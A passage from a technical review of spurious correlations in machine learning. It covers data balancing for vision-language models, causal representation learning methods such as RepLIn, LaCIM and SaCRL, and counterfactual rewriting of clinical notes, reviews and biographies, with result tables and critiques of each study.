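| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

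Pretraining barely reduced the difference between the sexes, and the penalty made the worst group much worse. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that another factor is probably involved, but the evidence for this is thin. With almost no difference between the sexes, a worst-group accuracy of 14.6% means that the model misclassified most men and most women of one hair colour. A penalty that is too strong has the same effect. The researchers also checked the other attributes recorded in CelebA and found no strong candidate for the missing factor, though several weak ones might add up. The procedure is useful for deciding what to try next, but it did not identify what was missing from the graph.

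### Which mistakes in a graph would show up

The same experiments show what would happen if someone relied on a wrong graph, and whether held-out data would reveal the error.

A missing factor would usually go unnoticed. Held-out images contain the same crosses as the training images, so the 76.9% accuracy on them does not reveal the later drop to 64.7%. If someone had recorded which side each cross was on, simple counting would show that side is associated with the label. Otherwise, the developer needs images from a source where the association is different.

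**An entangled feature** can go unnoticed because the model may still score well on balanced data. The entangled model scored 90.3%, compared with 87.1% for the model for which balancing worked. Checking each group separately can expose the problem. In the white-lung example, healthy patients get an average risk of 67% on inverted films and 0% on normal ones. But no check on held-out digits could have revealed the failure on high digits with red noise, because the data contained no such digits.

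A reversed arrow between input and label is the hardest error to notice. A developer who wrongly treated helpfulness as anti-causal would balance the reviews and see similar accuracy with the association (57.4%) and without it (58.3%). Neither number looks wrong, so the developer would notice the lost accuracy only by comparing this model with one trained on the original data with the penalty for causal tasks.

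Subbaswamy and colleagues warn about such mistakes in general, because adding one arrow can open a path that includes a shifting relationship. In the pneumonia graph, for example, a model that takes the hospital department as an input is stable when the style of the films changes. Suppose technicians also use a different scanner for patients who are too ill to move. This adds an arrow from pneumonia to style, and conditioning on the department doesn't block it, so the same model is no longer stable. Reversing an arrow can also open such a path by turning a variable in the middle of a chain into a collider.

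Data can narrow down the possible graphs, but usually only to a set of graphs that all imply the same independences. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. One is to build a stable predictor for each graph in the set, but only data from a new environment can then show which predictors are stable. The other is to look for a predictor that is stable under every graph in the set. This is safer, but such a predictor may have to ignore a lot of useful information, or may not exist. Both approaches start from recorded variables, which pixels and words do not provide.

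### Balancing data for vision-language models

Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, and nobody could list every nuisance factor in them. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing at this scale by training more than 150 models on a billion image-caption pairs each. They removed the correlation between perceived gender and occupation from the data.

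They also anticipated the problem of a missing factor. A model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So in some runs they also removed the correlation between gender and proxies that a language model had suggested, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This made the models less likely to favour one gender when an image contained no evidence of either. But it left more occupational bias than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the data could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

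In a later test with a newer architecture and better-filtered data, balancing with proxies reduced the largest gender gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of face images, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing "impactful but insufficient".

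More recent work suggests why so much bias remains. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a web dataset of 400 million images. A linear fit on how often things appear together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rest may come from indirect associations, like the one between cockpits and machines, which balancing individual pairs would miss. Some of it could also come from direct effects that a linear fit doesn't capture.

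Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models without further training. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model, worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) and correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.41).

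They also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points, but their averages give this mixed support. Models trained on one filtered dataset, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, but the two groups also differ in architecture. In another comparison, models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same web data both averaged 62.0%, although those trained on the filtered version were far more accurate on ImageNet. MetaCLIP-400M, a dataset balanced using metadata, did no better than OpenAI's original dataset of the same size (47.5% and 48.7%). Evening out the mix of subjects does not separate cars from their usual surroundings, as joint balancing would.

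Other researchers try to balance data without recorded groups. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common scores for choosing informative examples depend largely on the shortcut. They instead score the difficulty of the real features and the shortcut separately. Ordinary training on the examples selected this way, sometimes only 10% of the data, beat specialized methods. *DDB* (2025) uses an image generator to create the rare combinations, for example by replacing the bird in a typical photograph and keeping the background.

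In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to label possible shortcuts across web-scale data. They collected 124 naturally occurring shortcuts from GPT-4o's mistakes on existing tests, such as inferring rain from an umbrella when the sun is visibly shining. They tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier on questions involving these shortcuts, and none scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated images of some shortcuts and tested it on other shortcuts.

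| Fine-tuning data | Unfamiliar shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Images with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Equal mix with ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The model improved on shortcuts that nobody had listed, which no method based on a named nuisance factor can guarantee. But it may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since that answer was wrong for every misleading image. This would help explain why it got worse at ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary images recovered about half of that loss but lost about a third of the gain. The best mix depends on how often misleading images will occur in use, which cannot be determined from the training data.

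## Learning hidden attributes from images and text when the graph between them is known

Graph surgery failed on X-rays because no column recorded the style of each film. One response, called *causal representation learning*, is to train a network to produce the missing columns. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, such as one for the disease and one for the style, and the modeller applies the graph to those numbers. This is the most direct extension of the tabular method, but images alone do not determine what the columns should be.

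### Two sets of columns for the same films

Suppose two latent variables shape every X-ray, the severity of the disease (Y) and the exposure of the film (Z). They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables by rotating the axes 45 degrees:

Y′ = (Y + Z)/√2 and Z′ = (Z − Y)/√2.

Y′ and Z′ are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. A model that generates films from Y′ and Z′ can undo the rotation first, so it produces every film with the same probability as a model that uses Y and Z. We therefore can't tell from the films which model is right, however many we have.

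The difference matters when someone uses the columns. A film with severity 1 and exposure 1 has rotated values of 1.41 and 0. Changing only the exposure to −1 changes both rotated values, to 0 and −1.41. A modeller who mistook Z′ for the exposure and deleted it would be left with a column that depends equally on severity and exposure.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that keep the distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one. The proof also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution.

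Real images might have some structure that favours the right columns, so the researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true values of the latent variables. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of success do not always agree.

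An arrow between the latent variables makes the problem harder. If sicker patients get longer exposures, so that exposure Z equals severity Y plus independent noise U, then a model with latent variables Y and U and no arrow between them fits the films equally well. Knowing that severity influences exposure is not enough to determine which of the network's numbers is the exposure.

### Information that rules out the wrong columns

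A latent variable is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as its units. Labels are the simplest way to make a variable identifiable, since a few films with a recorded exposure would be enough to detect the rotation. Researchers have also used video, data from several environments, and interventions. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) uses pairs of examples from before and after an unknown intervention, similar to the pairs of bird photographs that differ only in the background.

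To see how an intervention helps, suppose technicians at one hospital set the exposure at random, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. In the original columns, only Z changes. In the rotated columns, both variances rise to 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6 appears. Anyone who knows that the technicians changed a single variable can therefore reject the rotation.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turn this idea into a theorem for two latent variables. They assume that:

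- the number of latent variables is known;
- the image is an exact, smooth and smoothly invertible function of them, and this function is the same in every environment;
- the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

Data from one ordinary environment and one perfect intervention on each variable then determine both variables and the arrow between them, up to the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each. A *perfect* intervention removes all influence of a variable's causes on it. The theorem also assumes that the ordinary and intervened distributions are not tuned to each other by coincidence. It does not require knowing which variable each intervention changed.

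With more variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each, so ten variables would need 20 environments. Zech and colleagues had X-rays from three sources, which differed in many ways at once. Imperfect interventions are generally not enough. For example, if technicians changed only the noise U and still gave sicker patients longer exposures, the model with no arrow would fit as well as before.

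Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether such methods work outside simulations. They used an existing laboratory device, a tunnel with a lamp, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. The researchers controlled all the latent variables, which were the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

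One method was given 60,000 real images of the tunnel, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each variable. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.285, compared with 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel. The main difference was noise in the lamp and camera, which the method's implementation assumes is absent. Methods from two other families also failed to recover the variables consistently, and most of the methods failed even on simulated data. But an ordinary network trained with the recorded settings as labels predicted them reliably from new images, so the images contained the information. For a developer who can record the attributes, training on labels is currently much safer than relying on an identifiability theorem.

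### Using examples in which someone cut the arrow

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) introduces RepLIn, a method that assumes the training data record two attributes, Y and Z, and that a person knows Y causes Z (Y → Z). Most of the data are *observational*, meaning Y still influences Z. The rest are *interventional*, meaning someone has set Z independently of Y. The model should predict Y equally well on both kinds of data.

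Graph surgery calculates what would happen if someone cut an arrow, whereas RepLIn learns from examples in which the arrow is absent. These interventional examples can also include combinations of Y and Z that are missing from the observational data. The weights in the bird experiments could not supply missing combinations.

RepLIn trains a separate representation for each attribute, φ_Y and φ_Z, and minimizes

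prediction error + λ₁ · dependence(φ_Y, φ_Z) + λ₂ · (1 − dependence of each representation on its own attribute).

It applies the middle term only to interventional examples. When the arrow is intact, good representations of Y and Z should be associated, so the same penalty would remove useful information. The last term prevents the network from achieving independence by learning nothing. The dependence measure, HSIC, is zero only when two variables are independent, provided the user chooses a suitable similarity function.

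Sreekumar and Boddeti analyse a linear model in which the input consists of one noisy signal of Y and one noisy signal of Z. In the observational data, Z is proportional to Y, so both signals help to predict Y. They prove that ordinary training always gives some weight to the signal of Z, unless all the data are interventional. If every coefficient and variance equals 1, the best predictors and their squared errors are:

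| Predictor of Y | Weight on signal of Y | Weight on signal of Z | Error, arrow intact | Error, arrow cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 1% interventional data | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary training, 50% interventional data | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Signal of Y only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Making the two representations independent leaves two useful solutions. In the right one, each representation uses its own signal. In the wrong one, they swap signals. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the right solution has the lower training error if the share of interventional data, β, satisfies

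β ≥ 1 − 1/|w| and β ≥ min( a/(2b + a), u/(v²w²a) ).

Here w is the strength of the arrow, v is the strength of Y's signal and u is the variance of its noise, while a is the variance of Y and b the variance of Z after the intervention. If all of these equal 1, β must be at least a third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this case it is much stricter than it needs to be, since the errors show that any share above zero would be enough.

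### Windmills, faces and comments

The clearest gains came on an artificial dataset of 40,000 points arranged like the blades of a windmill. Y determines a point's blade, and Z determines its distance from the centre, which is easier to learn than the blade. Y and Z always agree in the observational data. The table gives the accuracy in predicting Y when Y and Z are independent.

| Training method | 1% interventional data | 10% interventional data |
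|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary training, both kinds of data weighted equally | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.9% | 80.4% |
| RepLIn, both kinds of data weighted equally | 78.4% | 87.9% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 60%. The comparison slightly favours RepLIn, because it represented each attribute with two numbers while ordinary training used only one. Even so, IRM and group DRO used the same interventional examples without the information that the attributes are independent in them, and they did clearly worse.

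For images, Sreekumar and Boddeti used celebrity photographs from CelebA, with smiling as Y and gender as Z. For text, they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and predicted whether a comment was toxic when toxicity was associated with mentions of women. They intervened on toxicity in CivilComments, but cutting the arrow makes the two attributes independent whichever is the effect. In the table, both methods weight the two kinds of data equally.

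| Dataset and share of interventional data | Arrow intact: ordinary | Arrow intact: RepLIn | Arrow cut: ordinary | Arrow cut: RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 50% | 91.4% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| Portraits, 10% | 90.6% | 87.7% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Portraits, 5% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| Comments, 50% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Comments, 10% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
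| Comments, 1% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasise the relative drop in accuracy between the two settings, which was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller with RepLIn on the portraits. This measure overstates the benefit, because a model can also reduce the drop by getting worse where the arrow is intact. With 50% interventional data, lower accuracy on observational portraits accounts for about six sevenths of the reduction. Some of that loss is unavoidable for a model that gives up a shortcut. But a developer who mainly wants accurate predictions after the arrow is cut would gain only 1 to 2 points on the portraits and less than 1 on the comments.

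The interventions were also simulated. The researchers drew values for the two attributes and picked existing examples to match them, without altering any person or comment. The recorded attributes are therefore unrelated in the "interventional" data, as in joint balancing, but gender is still correlated with other properties of celebrity portraits, such as hairstyle. The same procedure created the arrow from smiling to gender, so the experiments do not test what happens when a person draws the wrong graph. Sreekumar and Boddeti expect that reversing the arrow into the intervened attribute would make RepLIn omit a constraint it needs.

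Larger graphs seem to require more interventional data. In an artificial problem with five attributes, RepLIn raised accuracy on one of them from 79.7% to 95.4% when half the data were interventional, but only from 76.2% to 78.8% when 30% were. At 10%, it scored 72.2%, below the 74.0% from ordinary training. The attributes were also easier to separate than in photographs, because each had its own block of numbers in the input.

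### One template graph and no record of the background

LaCIM, the method in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021), requires less information about each image. It needs the image's label and environment, but no record of the nuisance factor. It uses the same graph for every problem, with two groups of latent variables, the stable features X* and the context Z. X* causes the label, and X* and Z together produce the image. A hidden common cause links X* and Z, and the strength of that link differs between environments. For example, one photographer may go out on sunny mornings and mostly find dogs on grass, while another prefers snowy evenings and mostly finds cats.

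In environment e, the joint distribution is

Pₑ(X*, Z) · P(X | X*, Z) · P(Y | X*),

and only the first factor changes. LaCIM trains a generative network that learns a separate version of this factor for each environment and shares the other two. For a new image, it searches for the values of X* and Z that would best reproduce the picture, then predicts the label from X* alone.

Sun and colleagues prove that LaCIM can recover X* without mixing in Z if the link varies enough between environments and technical assumptions about noise, invertibility and the form of the distributions hold. There must be at least as many environments as values the hidden cause can take. With two environments, the conditions also allow at most three varying parameters for X* and three for Z. That is enough for one normally distributed variable whose mean and variance both change, but far too little to describe an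 animal or a brain.

The experiments used photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow, coloured digits, and brain scans for predicting Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy in the new environment was:

| Dataset and number of training environments | Ordinary training | IRM | Generative network without the split | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 8 | 60.3% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Cats and dogs, 14 | 59.3% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
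| Coloured digits, 2 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Brain scans, environments differ in age, 2 | 62.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Brain scans, environments differ in tau, 2 | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

Tau is a protein marker of the disease. The fairest test of the graph is to compare LaCIM with the generative network that does not separate X* from Z. Separating them added between 0.7 and 3 points. LaCIM had the best average on every dataset, but several of these gaps are about the size of the variation between runs. The digits were also much easier than in the original IRM test, where a quarter of the labels were wrong.

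LaCIM also requires the user to assume an arrow from X* to Y. Sun and colleagues defend this assumption for medical images by imagining a clinician who records the disease status during the scan, so that the hidden condition produces both the image and the label. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption for X-rays.

### Three candidate graphs

Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, needs only the label and the environment, like LaCIM. During training, it uses the data to choose one of three constraints, which are based on three hand-specified graphs. Although the paper's title includes the term "causal representation learning", the method is not designed to recover separate attributes such as exposure or gender.

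That choice is more reliable with more environments. On artificial data from one of the graphs, SaCRL chose correctly in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89% with three and 96.5% with four. It also outputs the difference in weight between its preferred constraint and the next one. The choice was right in 42% of runs when this difference was below 0.1, compared with 95% when it was above 0.5. A small difference is therefore a sign that the choice may be wrong, and a hand-drawn graph provides no such sign. In the collection of photographs and artworks, the difference was only 0.17 when the cartoons were held out, which corresponds to a correct choice in about 65% of runs on artificial data.

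Behnam and Wang's tests with published causal graphs included no anti-causal problem, because the way they built the tests ruled that structure out. Their evidence that the structure can be identified comes from artificial data and coloured digits. On the digits, SaCRL chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but this is weak evidence about the direction of the arrow. The environments differ only in how colour relates to the label. The mix of shapes and the relation between shape and label stay the same, so a representation that contains only the shape satisfies all three constraints, and the data give no grounds for rejecting any of them.

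### Small networks and large pretrained models

None of the papers that introduced these three methods reports results from a large pretrained model. RepLIn trained small networks on fixed features from ResNet-50 and BERT. Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that the ResNet-50 features, learned from ordinary photographs, are not ideal for faces. LaCIM's largest network had 38 million parameters, and SaCRL used the small ResNet-18.

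RepLIn would be the easiest to try on a current model, because it needs only the model's features and a small network on top. Sreekumar and Boddeti cite models such as CLIP and GPT-3 as a motivation, and hope that small amounts of experimental data could improve them. A test of RepLIn would have to compare it with a simple classifier trained on the same balanced examples. On Waterbirds, training such a classifier was enough to correct most of CLIP's errors on the worst group, so an independence penalty would have much less to correct.

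## Clinical notes and prompts: rewriting text so that only the shortcut changes

Learning a separate representation for each hidden attribute is hard. With text, developers can instead use a language model to rewrite a document as it might have looked with a different nuisance factor. They can then train a classifier on both versions, or average its predictions over them. The causal graph helps them decide what a rewrite should change, what it should leave alone and whether the label stays the same.

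### One note in two styles

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, study hospitals where patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers. A classifier that looks for a condition in clinical notes may then learn to recognise who wrote them. The graph has the same shape as the one Makar and colleagues used for birds:

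condition → relevant content → note ← caregiver

The association between a patient's condition and caregiver is not causal and may differ at another hospital. The graph has no arrow from caregiver to condition, so a note rewritten in another caregiver's style keeps its label.

In this invented example, a classifier has to detect heart failure. Dr Ames, who writes full sentences, sees most of the heart failure patients. Dr Boyd, who writes in abbreviations, sees most of the others. The table shows one of Dr Ames's notes rewritten in Dr Boyd's style.

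| Part of the note | Dr Ames's note | Faithful rewrite | Careless rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (wording must change) | Mrs K is a pleasant 71-year-old woman | 71F | Pleasant 71F |
| Main symptom (facts must stay) | increasingly short of breath for three days | worsening SOB, 3 days | SOB |
| Sign of heart failure (fact must stay) | needs three pillows to sleep | sleeps on 3 pillows | (missing) |
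| Blood pressure (must stay absent) | (not mentioned) | (not mentioned) | BP 150/90 |

The careless rewrite keeps "pleasant", a word Dr Ames habitually uses, so part of the shortcut remains. It also drops evidence of heart failure and adds a reading that nobody took. Feder and colleagues warn that if a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model may treat the readings as part of the caregiver's style and invent readings in its rewrite.

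Even the faithful rewrite relies on Feder and colleagues' assumption that the relevant content does not depend on the caregiver and can be recovered from any note. This assumption rules out the possibility that Dr Boyd would never have asked about pillows and so would have written a note that did not mention them.

### Borrowing a style from similar patients

Feder and colleagues use recorded metadata, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, to separate style from facts about the patients. They assume that among patients with the same metadata, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. They then use one of two methods to approximate the notes that other caregivers would have written.

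One method is to find notes that the target caregiver wrote about similar patients, show them to a language model, and ask it to rewrite the original note in that caregiver's style.

The other works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so it never produces a readable note. It borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose Dr Ames wrote a progress note about Mrs K during her stay, and its embedding is (2, 1). For a similar patient, Dr Ames wrote a progress note with embedding (3, 1), and Dr Boyd wrote the discharge summary, with embedding (4, −1). The change from progress note to discharge summary was (1, −2). Adding it to the embedding of Mrs K's progress note gives (3, −1), an estimate of the embedding of the discharge summary Dr Boyd would have written about her. This assumes that the change would have been the same for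 both patients, so it fails if one recovered and the other did not.

With N patients and K caregivers, training then minimizes the average error over all NK versions, real and estimated. If the estimates are exact, this average equals the error in a population where caregiver and condition are unrelated.

### Why rewriting can need less data

Reweighting targets the same population, but it relies on the few notes that break the usual pattern. In the bird example, where 90% of the photographs followed the pattern, 1,000 weighted examples were equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. At 98%, they would be equivalent to only about 78. With accurate rewrites, every patient appears in both styles, so all 1,000 contribute.

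Feder and colleagues derive upper limits on the error that reflect this difference. Only the limit for reweighting rises as the association between caregiver and condition gets stronger. But the limit for rewriting has an extra term for how far the rewritten notes are from the ones the caregivers would have written, and collecting more notes doesn't necessarily reduce that term.

In a simulation with eight caregivers, edits that moved the style only about a fifth of the way to the target still beat reweighting when there were 600 training examples and a strong association. With enough training data, reweighting did better.

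### Results within and across hospitals

The clinical experiments used MIMIC-III, a collection of more than two million notes from a Boston hospital, and tested the classifiers on notes from elsewhere. One task was to detect clues to a patient's identity that remained after software had removed names, dates and addresses. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that are flagged.

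| Training method | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting and an MMD penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Extra examples from a language model, no matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Estimated notes from other caregivers | 79.7 | 71.9 |

The unmatched examples helped slightly at the same hospital and not at all elsewhere, so more text alone does not explain the gain. The gain was larger when the classifier had to find medical conditions. On that task, the estimated notes raised precision at other hospitals by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, and clearly beat reweighting, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group DRO. But the hospitals also differ in their patients and record systems, so less reliance on caregivers' styles may explain only part of the improvement.

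These results come from embeddings and a small medical language model, PubMedBERT. The paper's main test of rewritten text used restaurant reviews, in which mentions of food correlated with the overall rating. Using matched reviews as a guide, GPT-4 rewrote each review as a more concise or less concise reviewer might have.

| Training data | Original reviews | Reviews with the planted association |
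|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighted | 84% | 68% |
| Rewrites of randomly paired reviews | 80% | 62% |
| Rewrites of matched reviews, food mentions not targeted | 84% | 70% |
| Rewrites of matched reviews, food mentions changed | 84% | 75% |

Choosing the right factor to change added 5 points over matching alone, but that version also had more rewrites (2,537 compared with 926). The classifier was a simple word-count model.

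### Removing and replacing the factor at test time

Few people can retrain a large language model, but anyone who can query one can rewrite the input first. Cotta and Maddison, in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, call their procedure out-of-context prompting. The same model does every step:

1. If the graph requires conditioning on the label, guess the label from the original text.
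2. Rewrite the text to remove every direct or indirect sign of Z, while keeping it typical of the guessed label.
3. Draw a new value of Z at random, with every value equally likely.
4. Rewrite the text again to include that value.
5. Classify the result.

The researchers usually repeated this three times and took the majority answer. For a note about an unemployed patient, the model might remove the patient's work history, add that the patient is employed, and then judge whether the note shows alcohol abuse.

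The graph determines whether to condition on the label, as it did for Veitch and colleagues' penalties. If the rewrites are accurate and the true label is available, predictions for texts with the same label have the same distribution for every value of Z, which is a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. Cotta and Maddison describe the model's ability to write a realistic alternative version of a document as their strongest assumption, since training data rarely contain two versions of the same document.

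The models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, in how often the model gave a particular answer. Where the graph requires it, the comparison is between texts with the same label. With the "ignore it" prompt, the model was told that using protected characteristics was illegal and asked to imagine a version of the text without them.

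| Task and nuisance factor | GPT-4-turbo: plain | "Ignore it" | Rewritten | Llama-3-70B: plain | "Ignore it" | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse in clinical notes, employment | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Toxic comments, religion | 18 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 26 | 22 |
| Nurse or surgeon, gender | 10 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 21 | 6 |
| Helpful reviews, sentiment | 22 | not tested | 3 | 7 | not tested | 3 |

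Across all tasks and models, rewriting reduced the gap in 23 of 27 comparisons. In the 24 comparisons that included the "ignore it" prompt, rewriting reduced the gap in 20, while the prompt reduced it in only 10. Each group contained only 50 to 100 texts, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Rewriting changed the average F1 score by no more than 0.05 for any model. The results for rewriting were weakest on the clinical notes, where an instruction worked as well as rewriting for GPT-4-turbo and better for Llama.

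Employment and drinking may be hard to separate in these notes. A sentence such as "lost his job after arriving drunk" contains both the nuisance factor (the job loss) and strong evidence for the label (the drunkenness). Removing the whole sentence makes the diagnosis harder, and replacing only the job loss may leave a sentence that no doctor would write.

### Averaging over every version

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to rewrite the text once for each possible value of Z, including the original value. The classifier scores every version, and the method takes a weighted average of the scores. Their graph is the anti-causal one from the clinical notes.

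This graph makes it possible to work out what averaging does. When an ideally trained classifier sees a version with value z, its log-odds are the correct log-odds plus a constant,

log [ P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0) ],

which depends only on z. Suppose 95% of paralegals in the training data are women and 95% of attorneys are men, with equal numbers of each. A biography's job description gives a 70% chance that its subject is a paralegal. The classifier outputs 98% for the female version and 11% for the male one, and the plain average is 54%. For a biography with a true chance of 30%, the average is 46%. Equal weights therefore put the biographies in the right order but pull both probabilities too close to 50%.

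Correcting the probabilities requires weighting each version by the share of training examples with the same content that had its value of Z. For the first biography, the weights are 68% for the female version and 32% for the male one, which brings the average back to 70%. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the classifier, used as a language model, assigns to each version of the text. They add three checks that need no labels and revert to equal weights if any check fails.

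They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on distinguishing attorneys from paralegals and on grading solutions to mathematics problems when the user had added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the fine-tuning data, gender strongly predicted the label in the first task and the user's opinion did in the second. Both associations were reversed in the test data. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

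| Method | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Mathematics, not fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Out-of-context prompting | not tested | 0.55 | not tested | 0.78 |
| All versions, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| All versions, weights chosen by the checks | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original text, fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 | not applicable |

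The models that had not been fine-tuned mostly repeated the user's opinion, which was usually wrong in this test. Averaging stopped that, but their accuracy rose only from 28% to 57%, so they still graded mathematics poorly. The fine-tuned models in the table learned to predict the whole text. When fine-tuning covered only the answer, balanced data worked much better on mathematics than averaging did (0.79 against 0.68), and the text probabilities gave poor weights. The checks detected this and selected equal weights.

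When the shortcut still worked as it had in training, the fine-tuned models scored lower with averaging than with the original text. Their scores fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on mathematics and from 0.99 to 0.92 on occupations. Matton and colleagues did not compare averaging with an instruction to ignore the opinion or the gender.

### How faithful are the rewrites?

Feder and colleagues show an artificial discharge summary and a version that GPT-4 rewrote in another doctor's style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of high blood pressure who arrived with fever, cough and shortness of breath, and whose chest X-ray showed abnormalities in both lungs. The rewrite describes a "middle-aged man" with fever and cough. It omits the high blood pressure and the X-ray finding, and mentions breathlessness only in the instructions for an inhaler. It keeps the diagnosis of pneumonia, so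 it would be a usable training example for that condition, but it would teach a classifier for high blood pressure to find a condition that the text no longer mentions.

Feder and colleagues read the generated text and found its quality satisfactory, and they suggest comparing it systematically with human rewrites in future work. They also argue that errors in the text matter only if they harm the final classifier, and they measured that classifier's accuracy. This argument is reasonable for their test hospitals, but good average accuracy could hide the loss of a condition that is rare in the data.

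Matton and colleagues checked their edits more strictly. In the mathematics task, software replaced the opinion sentence, so the edits were exact. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet judged the result. Automatic checks then tested for leftover gender markers and large changes in length. The researchers discarded edits that still failed after one correction.

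The same biographies appeared in three test sets with different mixes of men and women. If the edits left no trace of the original gender, averaging would give the same score on all three. With the chosen weights, the fine-tuned models had AUCs of 0.930, 0.924 and 0.921, so any remaining traces had little effect.

This test is weaker evidence about real biographies than it seems. The test sets included only paralegals whom the editor could describe as a man, as a woman and without gender. Only 48 of these were men, but the reversed test set needed 276 male paralegals, so at least 228 were women whom the editor had already turned into men. Reversing its own edits may be easier for an editor than changing text that a person wrote.

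The rewriting model may also rely on the shortcut it is supposed to remove. In out-of-context prompting, a model that misclassifies a female surgeon as a nurse will then try to keep her biography consistent with nursing when it rewrites the text. A separate editor avoids this problem, but it could still make a paralegal's duties sound more senior when it changes the subject to a man, and a judge with the same bias might accept the edit.

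Cotta and Maddison measured invariance directly on artificial texts for which they had every version. They asked GPT-4o-mini questions that invite irrelevant associations, such as what someone who likes koalas eats. Rewriting made the answers more consistent across versions in all three tasks, but never completely consistent. They suggest the model's rewrites only approximate the true alternatives.

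### When people write the counterfactuals

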